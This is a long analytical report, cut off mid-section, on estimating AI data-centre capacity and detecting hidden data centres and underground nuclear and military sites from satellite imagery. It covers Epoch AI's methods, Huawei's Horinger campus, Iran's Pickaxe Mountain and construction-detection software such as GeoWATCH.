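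Abilene has more sources to compare than most sites, where estimates depend more on the cooling formula. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the formula could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its results have so far fallen between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites, but this range makes it look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the formula after comparing it with those estimates. Epoch AI more cautiously states that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

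Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The formula does not cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one of them can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

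### Coverage and building speed

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that they held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or about 15% of all AI computing capacity delivered to customers. According to Epoch AI, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of delivered capacity by mid-September 2026, and 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW by the end of November.

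Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, so between 22% and 70% may be missing from it. Most of the missing sites are probably ordinary ones that nobody has examined. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* sets the threshold for inclusion at roughly 100 MW, lower outside the United States, and warns that smaller sites are harder to find. Only three of the 86 sites in the database in September were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building.

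At the sites tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time was a projection for Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Later images can test these forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. By the end of November 2026, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 676 MW of IT power and Microsoft's Fayetteville site, near Atlanta, had 636 MW. Adding the usual 20% to 50% for cooling and other overheads gives facility power of 810 to 1,010 MW for Meta and 760 to 950 MW for Microsoft, so Microsoft's site was still below 1 GW and Meta's probably was too.

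Colossus 2 was also late. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images in January 2026 showed only 350 MW of cooling capacity, despite claims of 1 GW. Epoch AI put its IT power at 946 MW in early November and 1,246 MW by the end of the month. Part of that increase may reflect when a new image became available.

China can build as quickly. Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, finished the first 120 MW of a campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Lebanon 24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports that Al Jazeera's open-source unit found farmland and a small village at the site in images from July 2025, and that the first phase was in use about 15 months later. It puts that phase at nearly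 200 MW, so the two reports may be counting different things. The campus has no central chiller plant, because its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. A formula fitted to chillers might therefore misjudge how much heat leaves the buildings.

### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), whose researchers followed the silo fields, has also studied data centres. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and the start of a road. An image from May 2024 already shows two fenced construction yards, but the public could not have known their purpose until the announcement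 five months later.

Khazna's later announcements were less reliable. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It moved its schedule from operation in the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an initial phase in December 2026. FAS considers the new schedule much more realistic.

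Images can also show whether a company keeps to its permits. In 2024 officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025, and xAI began removing turbines after public complaints. A satellite image from October showed 12. At the same site, FAS estimated the capacity of a new substation at 150 MW because it was about as large as a neighbouring one whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's announcement gave the same figure.

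FAS considers satellite images well suited to following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic to anyone who does not know where to look. Epoch AI's search in Mississippi is consistent with this, since the researchers already knew the county and the owner. Once a site is running, little changes outside except the number of parked cars. FAS suggests that analysts might estimate the number of server rows from images of the foundations. It adds that thermal images could also help, but leaves testing them to future research. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, records heat at 3.5 m resolution.

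### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Permits are much harder to obtain in China, so estimates there rely more on images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Huawei announced the campus, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* notes, and crews began to clear the land on 8 October 2023 after an official ceremony. The surrounding district openly promotes its 62 data-centre projects, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). Horinger therefore tests how well outsiders can measure a Chinese site, but not whether they could find a hidden one.

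The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, distinguishable only by their cooling equipment. The roofs in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, which suggests those buildings do not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the south and west zones have dense cooling, and the formula estimates their IT power at 286 MW. As cross-checks, Xataka reports a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.

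Images also showed which buildings were running. One showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and others showed coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments as the fans turn. From these signs, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's start of operation to June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began, and the next two buildings' to May and August 2026. The fourth showed no sign of operation, and the researchers expected it to start in December.

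The images could not show what was inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each one with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. Epoch AI also multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the district. This cut the total from 286 to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW is for the three running buildings. The resulting estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

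Official figures do not narrow that range much. Local authorities put the district's AI computing capacity at 146,000 petaflops, according to El Español, which does not specify whether they counted 8-bit or 16-bit operations. One petaflop is a million billion operations a second. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, more than the official total for the whole district. If the authorities counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the rate of 8-bit ones, their figure equals about 148,000 H100e, and Huawei's share would be 55%.

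Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The share is 5.5% using Epoch AI's end-of-November figure of 1.475 million H100e for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one at Ulanqab and one at Wuhu. They would have missed a large site outside those hubs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips it rents abroad. Horinger accounts for about 3% of the 2.8 million.

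### Could a state hide a data centre?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the massive chillers of a large site are hard to hide. They have to be large because a gigawatt of electricity becomes a gigawatt of heat. Covering the halls would not help much, although domes helped to hide the silos at Yumen. Meta houses part of its Prometheus data centre in weatherproof tents, but 404 Media reports that Epoch AI still used the cooling equipment to estimate its capacity. In many countries the power supply would also attract attention. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at around 90% of Britain's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 25% of Japan's. One gigawatt would therefore take about 3% of Britain's, which the grid operator could hardly overlook. It would be a much smaller share in China or the United States, which have far larger grids.

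The heat and power demand of a gigawatt site can be measured, but the conclusion that nobody could keep one secret is a judgement. Epoch AI measured sites that it already knew about, mostly because their owners had announced them. Its coverage estimate cannot rule out a secret site either. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100 equivalents delivered by chipmakers. If that total is right, 11 million of them (55%) are outside the database, and a site with 1 GW of IT power and modern Nvidia chips would hold only about 1.2 million.

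A state could also spread a gigawatt of capacity across twenty 50 MW sites. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, each would hold about 62,000 H100e, three-quarters of the estimate for Horinger. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites of this size. Some might need no new building, since smaller data centres can occupy existing commercial or industrial premises, according to FAS. Dispersal would make it harder to train one large model, because the 20 sites would need fast links between them, but it matters less for running finished models. A state without Nvidia's chips would need more sites for the same computing power, since at Horinger's ratio 50 MW yields only about 24,000 H100e.

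A data centre could also be hidden inside another kind of facility. A steelworks already has a large substation, cooling towers and a heavy power load, so moving chips into one of its halls might change little that a satellite can see. xAI openly did something similar when it put the first Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis. Turbines, substations and chillers then appeared outside, but a steelworks would need fewer additions. Observers might notice that deliveries of ore or scrap had stopped, or that a row of generators had appeared. A plant beside a river could also release its heat into the water, with no need for rooftop fans. Nobody knows how often analysts would catch such a conversion, and both sides of the argument rely on judgement.

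Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI therefore combine satellite monitoring with power, supply-chain and inspection data. Examples include an early survey by Wasil and co-authors (2024), a 2025 Oxford report, and the reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the objection that states would cheat. Supply-chain data might help most against a hidden site in China. At Horinger's ratio, a secret one-gigawatt site would need about 480,000 H100e of chips, a sixth of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. But that estimate has a range of 3 million H100e, so outsiders would not notice the missing chips unless they could count China's chips much more precisely.

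## Tunnels and underground plants

A roof hides the work inside a building, but putting a plant underground also hides its size. Iran, North Korea and China have all put military or nuclear facilities under mountains. Outsiders have found many of these sites, usually from traces of digging on the surface, but have learned much less about what is inside.

### What digging shows from above

New roads are often the first sign of a tunnel. In June 2007 a satellite photographed two new roads on a mountain about 2 km south of Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. No tunnel entrance was visible, but Albright and Brannan (2007), in *New Tunnel Construction at Mountain Adjacent to the Natanz Enrichment Complex*, pointed to heaps of soil and rock and to a fenced area that could hold explosives for blasting. They concluded that Iran was digging a tunnel, and later images confirmed it.

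The entrances, called portals, are better evidence but can look like those of a mine. In *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (2022), the blogger Jacob Bogle explains that he took one site near Hamhung for a mine until he noticed what looked like blast doors. He still could not rule out that it had once been a mine.

A finished plant needs air, power and cooling, and some of the equipment usually stands outside. Two ventilation buildings and 24 industrial chillers served Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Prioritizes Removal and Dispersal of Industrial Chillers at Natanz* reports that Iran disconnected 23 of the chillers and scattered them around the site after American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025. Attackers can also target the vents. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026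 Construction Activity* (2026) describes how American bombers dropped 12 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs above a ventilation shaft that led to the centrifuge hall at Fordow, Iran's other main enrichment plant. A builder who learned from this would try to disguise the vents or put them far from the halls.

Radar can sometimes detect a tunnel because the ground above it sinks. Analysts compare the phase of the echoes in two radar images taken from the same orbit. The phase shifts by one full cycle if the ground moves away from the satellite by half a wavelength, which is about 2.8 cm for Sentinel-1. A long series of images can reveal movements of a few millimetres.

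Radar measurements of surface sinking are much less useful for tunnels that are deep or in hard rock. Engineers often estimate the maximum sinking above a tunnel in soft ground as V/(2.5*i*), where V is the volume of ground lost per metre of tunnel and *i* is about half the tunnel's depth. If a tunnel is 6 m wide and 8 m high, and the ground loses 1% of the excavated volume, V is 0.48 m³ per metre. The surface then sinks by about 1.9 cm if the tunnel is 20 m deep, but by less than 4 mm if it is 100 m deep. Granite would lose far less than 1%, so radar would probably detect nothing unless part of the tunnel collapsed.

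### From a spoil heap to floor space

The rock that miners remove, called *spoil*, gives the only direct measure of how much they have dug. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so analysts divide the volume of the heap by a *bulking factor*. Dividing the result by the height of the rooms gives the floor area:

floor area = heap volume ÷ (bulking factor × room height)

A heap of 100,000 m³ with a bulking factor of 1.5 implies a hole of about 67,000 m³, or some 13,000 m² of floor if the rooms are 5 m high. That is about a third of the floor area of one of the first two drone halls at Alabuga. The bulking factor varies with the rock. Engineering ToolBox's *Soil and Rock* gives an expansion of 50 to 60% for dolomite but 75 to 80% for granite. With a factor of 1.8, the same heap implies about 11,000 m² of floor. Rooms 10 m high would halve either floor area.

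Only part of this floor can hold machines, because an access tunnel 500 m long, 6 m wide and 8 m high takes up 24,000 m³ of the 67,000 m³. The rest would make about 8,500 m² of rooms 5 m high.

Analysts can measure a spoil heap by building a height model from sharp images taken at different angles. *Automatic Stockpile Volume Monitoring using Multi-view Stereo from SkySat Imagery* (2021) did this for a coal yard. It subtracted the height of the ground, added up the volume above it and fitted the results to measurements made at the site. The yard was flat, so the ground was easy to model. Miners often tip spoil down a mountainside, where analysts would need a height model from before the digging began.

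Sonjesan, a site north-east of Pyongyang on Bogle's list, allows a comparison between floor area estimated from entrances and the amount of spoil. Bogle estimated from the spoil that workers had removed at least 100,000 m³. He also estimated a potential floor area of 95,700 m² by drawing a rectangle through the four entrances. Rooms 5 m high over that whole area would have produced about 720,000 m³ of spoil at a bulking factor of 1.5, about seven times his minimum estimate. Either the rooms fill only a small part of the rectangle or workers carted most of the rock away. Floor areas estimated from the distance between entrances are therefore especially uncertain, including Bogle's figure of at least 291,000 m² for a suspected missile-parts factory at Tonghungsan.

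Removing spoil is not hard. Clearing a heap of 100,000 m³ with 10 m³ lorries would take 10,000 trips, or about 14 a day for two years, which would hardly stand out on a road to a quarry. According to Bogle, many North Korean sites have no heaps because workers carried the rock away to hide the size of the facility. Spoil can also be moved for practical reasons. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (May 2022) reported that crews at the test site had spread fresh spoil on the access roads, probably to strengthen them, which would make estimates of tunnel length and depth less precise.

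Visible spoil gives a lower limit on new digging, but it doesn't indicate the size of a plant in a natural cave or an old mine, where the space already exists.

### Who found Iran's buried sites

Dissidents, intelligence agencies and image analysts have each claimed some credit for exposing Iran's nuclear sites. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about two secret sites, Natanz and Arak. The group also accused front companies of buying nuclear material and equipment for the sites (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

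Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, cites reports by the journalist Mark Hibbs that US agencies had suspected a secret enrichment plant at Natanz since about the end of 2001, based on images and procurement data. The agencies gave the site's exact coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, in mid-2002, a few weeks before the press conference. The dissidents wrongly described Natanz as a fuel production plant. Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security was the first to identify it publicly as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002.

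The Americans also had human sources. Lewis (2006) cites a book in which Ron Suskind reports that US intelligence recruited a member of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers, who included Iran.

Fordow, near the city of Qom, stayed out of public view for longer. Iran told the IAEA about the site on 21 September 2009, and US officials briefed reporters four days later. A senior official said Iran had disclosed it only because it knew US intelligence had found it. Common Dreams (2009) disputes that motive, arguing that US agencies did not know why Iran had come forward and that Iran may have feared an attack less than it did in 2007. Neither account credits outside image analysts with the discovery.

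Iran told the IAEA that construction at Fordow had begun in 2007. The agency replied in November 2009 that commercial satellite images showed building work between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought such images, but Planet's near-daily coverage did not yet exist and there was no publicly known reason to examine that mountain.

The table compares these cases with three later ones. The start dates are the earliest the evidence supports, so work at Natanz may have begun well before 2001.

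| Site | First signs of work | First public report | Detection lag | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main halls | by about late 2001 | 14 August 2002 | at least 8 months | dissidents |
| Fordow | 2002, then 2006 | 25 September 2009 | 3 to 7 years | US officials, after Iran's letter |
| Small tunnels near Natanz | between January and June 2007 | 9 July 2007 | under 6 months | image analysts |
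| Pickaxe Mountain | autumn 2020 | 30 October 2020 | weeks | image analysts, after Iran announced the project |
| Behjatabad | December 2025 | by 25 November 2026 | under 12 months | image analysts |

The short lags near Natanz reflect how closely analysts were already watching the area. The lag was much longer near North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre, even though it is among the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. A tunnel in the adjacent town of Bungang, in a low hill surrounded by houses, first appeared in an image from March 2004, but 38 North's *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon* (2020) presented it as a new discovery 16 years later.

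Analysts can find a tunnel quickly and still not know its purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* notes that Iran has never explained the tunnels that Albright and Brannan found in 2007. The tunnels appeared dormant for more than a decade before work resumed around 2020. After the strikes of June 2025, crews reinforced the entrances with concrete slabs and soil. The Institute suspects that Iran may have moved enriched uranium there during the war, but no inspector has been inside.

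### Pickaxe Mountain

The larger complex south of Natanz, at Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La (known to Americans as Pickaxe Mountain), is the best-documented case of underground construction. After an explosion destroyed Iran's centrifuge assembly building in July 2020, Iran promised a replacement in "the heart of the mountains", so analysts knew roughly where to look and what Iran said it was building.

The Institute for Science and International Security published its first report on the new construction at Natanz on 30 October 2020. In December, *Iran Is Moving Key Facility at Nuclear Site Underground, Satellite Images Show* (Koettl, 2020) described two tunnel entrances on either side of a ridge. By January 2021, sharper images allowed Albright, Burkhard and Pabian to locate the entrances with certainty (*Update on Natanz*, 2021).

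Images also showed construction problems. Albright and Burkhard's *Iran Adds Expected Fourth Tunnel Entrance* (2022) reports that in October 2022 water was apparently flowing from two of the four portals, while two of the three spoil heaps were still growing. Albright and Burkhard thought the work was going more slowly than expected. If the new plant matched the destroyed one, it could assemble about 8,000 centrifuges a year. That figure came from an expert who knew the design of the destroyed plant, which was meant to assemble 200 a week, and it could not have come from images of the mountain.

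Estimates of the complex's size and depth are rough. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023) describes each portal as about 6 m wide and 8 m high, and reports an estimate by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that the halls are 80 to 100 m deep. The center's Jeffrey Lewis put the floor area at 10,000 m² or more and considered the site too big for its stated purpose. Albright, Burkhard and Hannah concluded in *Iran’s Natanz Tunnel Complex* (2022) that the halls would be deeper than Fordow's.

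The James Martin Center based its depth estimate partly on the spoil heaps. CSIS correctly objects that a tunnel produces the same amount of spoil whether it runs up, down or level, so spoil cannot be used to work out depth or layout. But analysts can also measure how high the peak rises above the portals. That height is the greatest depth a level tunnel could have, though the halls may not lie under the peak.

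In 2025 crews built a wall around the mountain and started a fence behind it. Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes*, took the wall as a sign that Iran expected to start operating the site fairly soon. CSIS said construction sped up after the June war, while Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, saw late-stage work but no acceleration. CSIS's later radar analysis found relatively little change between April 2024 and January 2026, except for some in late 2025, which gives some support to the view that work did not accelerate.

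For that analysis, CSIS compared six years of Sentinel-1 radar images with free Sentinel-2 photographs. From 2020 to April 2024, the satellites recorded heavy construction and a lot of bare soil. Since January 2026, radar echoes along the roads have strengthened and the area of bare soil has shrunk, which suggests traffic and hard surfaces rather than new digging. High-resolution images from July and August 2026 showed fresh concrete on the roads and portals, and crews flattening and removing the spoil. CSIS concluded that work had probably moved from excavation to construction inside the mountain.

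The site's contents remain in dispute. In July 2026, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges there after the June 2025 war. David Albright, the Institute's president, also thought some had probably been moved there, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the claim. It doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuing, security had not increased and all visible vehicles seemed to be for construction.

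These views are compatible, since Iran could store centrifuges in an unfinished plant. A covered lorry carrying centrifuges would look much like one carrying cement. The IAEA could settle the question, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, has repeatedly said that Iran has never let inspectors in (DW). In late November 2026, President Trump said that the US had seen no "real activity" there recently (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*).

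The same week, the Institute published images of another tunnel complex, at Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear site at Isfahan. It credited Ben Tzion Macales with identifying the site first. Lebanon 24's *صور فضائية تكشف تحصينات سرية.. إيران تسرّع بناء منشأة غامضة!* reproduces the Institute's statement, including Vantor's chronology from Sentinel-2 images. Crews cleared ground between 7 and 12 December 2025, began a road by 11 January and started work at the first tunnel area by 3 April. A spoil heap appeared on 28 April and a second tunnel area on 12 June.

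Free images were therefore enough to date each step, at least for someone who already knew the location. By 24 November a sharp image showed at least four active tunnel entrances. The Institute expects the outer fence to enclose about 50 km². It thinks the site could be a missile base or have another military use, but it cannot rule out a nuclear one. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook that the tunnels resemble those of Iranian missile bases but that it was too early to be sure.

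### Tunnels near Hami and a complex in Beijing

In 2021, while studying the Hami silo field, the Federation of American Scientists found a growing complex in the mountains next to it, with large heaps of soil and what appeared to be four tunnels. An underground cable seemed to connect the complex to the silos. A similar site was under construction 60 km to the west. The researchers suggested that the tunnels might store missiles or warheads, but stressed that this was speculation.

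Builders sometimes dig a trench, build inside it and cover the structure with soil. Analysts can see the layout until it is covered. At Hami and Ordos the same researchers photographed three large parallel tubes in trenches, connected by passages, but could not determine their function. At Jilantai the Federation measured two drive-through tunnels, each about 350 m long and 13 m wide, with a 20 m wide section at one end. That is about 5,000 m² of floor, enough in theory for a dozen lorries carrying DF-41 missiles.

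The most speculative case is a large military complex in south-west Beijing, which the Financial Times described in 2025. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes that the newspaper found a high-security site of about 1,500 acres (6 km²), ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction. He thinks it is probably a protected command centre but could also hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

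Webster argues that a command centre would justify the heavy security, that the site has room to expand, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He adds that one large site is better than several distant ones for training a large model. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and calls his own check preliminary and non-specialist.

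His argument shows only that the site is large enough, which is weak evidence because any big military headquarters would have room for computers. He compares the site with a 92-acre Meta campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres (4 million square feet) is the floor area Meta announced for its buildings. Meta's land there covers about 2,250 acres, more than the Beijing complex.

The lake might even make a large data centre easier to find. Warm water loses very roughly 40 watts per square metre for each degree above its normal temperature, so a lake of 1 km² would have to warm by about 25 °C to shed a gigawatt. A thermal camera would be very unlikely to miss that. Shedding 50 MW would warm the lake by little more than 1 °C, which analysts could easily mistake for an effect of the weather. Webster's idea is therefore more plausible for a modest computing centre than for the huge campus he has in mind.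 The power supply would pose the same problem as at other secret data centres.

### How long it takes to build underground

Neither Iran nor North Korea publishes what its tunnels cost, so construction time is the better guide to how much harder it is to build underground. After the 2020 explosion, Iran also set up an interim centrifuge assembly plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) suggests Iran did so because the tunnels would take so long. The interim plant opened in April 2021, nine months after the explosion. More than five years later, crews were still working on the tunnels. The comparison exaggerates the extra time needed to build underground, since an interim plant can be small and Iran may have used an existing building.

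At Alabuga, by comparison, builders finished the shell of a 38,500 m² hall in eight months, or about 4,800 m² a month. If Pickaxe Mountain has 10,000 m² of floor, Lewis's minimum, and the main excavation took the three and a half years to April 2024, the rate there was about 240 m² a month, or one-twentieth of Alabuga's. Even if the complex is three times that size, the rate was less than one-sixth of Alabuga's.

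Underground plants take longer to build than surface halls, and drilling is only part of the reason. If each tunnel face advances 3 m a day in a passage 6 m wide and 8 m high, it yields 144 m³ of solid rock a day. At that rate, excavating a complex of 10,000 m² with 5 m ceilings would take about a year from one face or three months from four. But crews must also support the rock, pump out water and remove spoil through the same few entrances, whereas builders on open ground can put cranes and workers on every side of a hall at once. The work at Behjatabad suggests that Iran can start tunnels much faster than it did at Pickaxe Mountain, although outsiders do not know how far the Behjatabad tunnels extend.

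Some underground projects are never completed. According to Bogle, North Korea began digging an underground runway at Kang'da-ri in 1998 and appeared to stop in 2018 with the base unfinished. Crews worked on another project near Hamhung from 1996 until at least 2008 and later removed nearly all the buildings. Bogle suspects leaks or collapses there.

North Korea runs weapons factories underground. The Kanggye General Tractor Plant, which makes ammunition and short-range missiles, covers 99 hectares on the surface and has entrances into a hill 1.8 km long. Bogle cites an estimate of at least 20,000 workers but gives no output figure. Landsat satellites recorded an explosion there in November 1991 that destroyed an area nearly a kilometre wide. North Korea has never publicly acknowledged the explosion.

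Records show the output of Germany's wartime Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen. Engineers had dug the core of its tunnels to store fuel. After British bombers hit the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the SS forced concentration-camp prisoners to enlarge and convert the tunnels. The first V-2 ballistic missiles left the plant around the end of that year, and by late 1944 it was making more than 600 a month. About 20,000 prisoners died in the camps that supplied the plant and related projects.

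Mittelwerk delivered its first missiles in about four months because the main tunnels already existed. A state that converted a disused mine today could save time in the same way and would leave a smaller spoil heap than if it dug new tunnels. It would still have to bring in power, air and materials through entrances that satellites can photograph.

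## Searching whole regions by computer

Outside researchers have usually found unannounced construction because they knew where to look or what shape to look for. Eveleth, for example, spotted the Yumen silos by eye because he already knew what the shelters at Jilantai looked like. Software can search images of a whole country much faster than a person can. So far it detects objects with a familiar, distinctive shape well, and construction in general much less well.

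### Searching for a known shape

*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes software from the American defence company Lockheed Martin that searches satellite images for one type of object at a time. In a blind test on fracking wells in North Dakota, its recall was 0.90 and its precision 0.85. *Recall* is the share of real wells that the software found, and *precision* is the share of flagged places that really were wells. Researchers often combine the two in one number, the F1 score:

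F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect search scores 1. The score drops sharply if either recall or precision is poor, so a search with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 scores only 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.5. The well search scored 0.88.

The same software searched all of Pennsylvania, 119,000 km², in two hours on a single graphics processor and found 3,200 wells. At that speed it would search China in about a week. Searching for small objects takes longer because it requires sharper images. For example, a search of Crimea for aircraft took 12 hours.

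Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) applied the same general approach to air-defence sites in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*. Wells and air-defence sites are common and follow standard layouts, so developers have many examples to train the software on. In early 2021 there were only 11 known silo domes or tents at Jilantai to learn from, and for a new kind of plant there would be no examples.

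### The SMART programme

The most ambitious public attempt to find construction of any kind is SMART, the Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence, set it up because analysts cannot keep up with the growing number of images by hand, according to IARPA's *SMART*. Its programme manager, Jack Cooper, told IARPA that automated search "won't ever be perfect" but could free analysts for work that needs expertise. Five teams, one led by the American software company Kitware, competed to search areas of around 1,000 km² in images spanning eight years, according to Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview*.

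*Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) describes the task that the programme's test team set. The software had to find building sites larger than 8,000 m² (80 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image) and identify when work began and ended. These sites included shopping centres, blocks of flats, schools and churches as well as factories, power plants and warehouses, but not golf courses or solar farms.

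The team marked the construction sites in 25 regions covering 4,600 km² in total. It gave 17 regions to the competitors for training and kept eight for testing. Official records of building projects were incomplete or unavailable in many countries, so staff searched more than seven years of Google Earth images by eye. The scores therefore measure agreement with human searchers, and the software lost points if it found a site the staff had overlooked.

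### How GeoWATCH finds a site

Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024) describe Kitware's GeoWATCH system in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*. The system resamples images from Landsat, Sentinel-2 and the sharper WorldView satellites to 10 m. For each type of satellite, it merges a year's images into one by taking the median value of every pixel. A trained model then scores how likely each pixel in each merged image is to be part of a building site.

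The software next keeps the pixels whose highest yearly score is above 0.375. It draws outlines around them and discards any smaller than 7,200 m² or larger than 8 km². To date a site, it averages the scores inside the outline year by year and drops the years below 0.3. Suppose a plot scores 0.1 in 2017, 0.6 in 2018, 0.5 in 2019 and 0.2 in 2020. Its highest score is above 0.375, so it counts as a site, and the software dates the work to 2018 and 2019.

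In the second stage, GeoWATCH examines only these candidate sites, at 2 m resolution. It uses every available WorldView image and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image of each month. The model now scores two phases, site preparation and active construction. The first image that shows site preparation gives the start date, and the last one that shows active construction gives the end date. The software rejects sites that score below 0.3.

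The size limits could cause a search to miss secret sites. A standard dome at Yumen covers 4,125 m², which is too small to pass the first stage unless the software also counted the cleared ground around it. The halls at Alabuga are well above the minimum, but the software would discard a single clearing of 10 km² as too large.

### Why yearly images remove cloud but delay warning

A Sentinel-2 satellite passes over a place about 73 times a year. If 20% of the passes are clear, about 15 give a usable reading of any one pixel. The quality masks supplied with the images mark most cloudy pixels but miss some, so suppose that three of the 15 readings are really cloud. The median, which is the eighth value in order of brightness, is still a reading of the ground, whereas the three bright clouds would distort an ordinary average. Greenwell, Crall and colleagues (2024) note in *WATCH*, an earlier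 account of the system, that merging images this way also removes shadows and glare.

However, a median shows only what was there for more than half of the year. If crews clear a field in September, bare soil appears in only a third of that year's images and the median still shows crops. The clearing first appears in the next year's merged image, which is complete 16 months after work began. If clear images are spread evenly over the year, the delay averages a year and ranges from six months for work that starts at the end of June to 18 months for work that starts at the beginning of July. At Alabuga, builders finished most shells in three to eleven months, so many halls would have had a roof before the software could flag the site.

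The published tests also let the software use images taken after the date it was assessing. For each date, the model in *WATCH* used 11 images spanning three years before to three years after. The later images help to distinguish a building site from a ploughed field because they show the finished building, but someone who wants an early warning does not have them yet. Goldberg and colleagues said one of the programme's next steps was to process new images in small batches as they arrive.

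Merging images over a shorter period would cut the delay. With daily passes and a 20% chance of a clear view, the Doves would supply about six clear images a month, enough to compute a median. The test team planned to assess how much Planet's images would add. Radar could fill gaps in cloudier regions, but SMART's four image sources were all optical.

### How well the software did

Greenwell and colleagues report results for each of the 17 labelled regions, using only free images from Landsat and Sentinel-2. The mean F1 score was 43%, and regions varied enormously:

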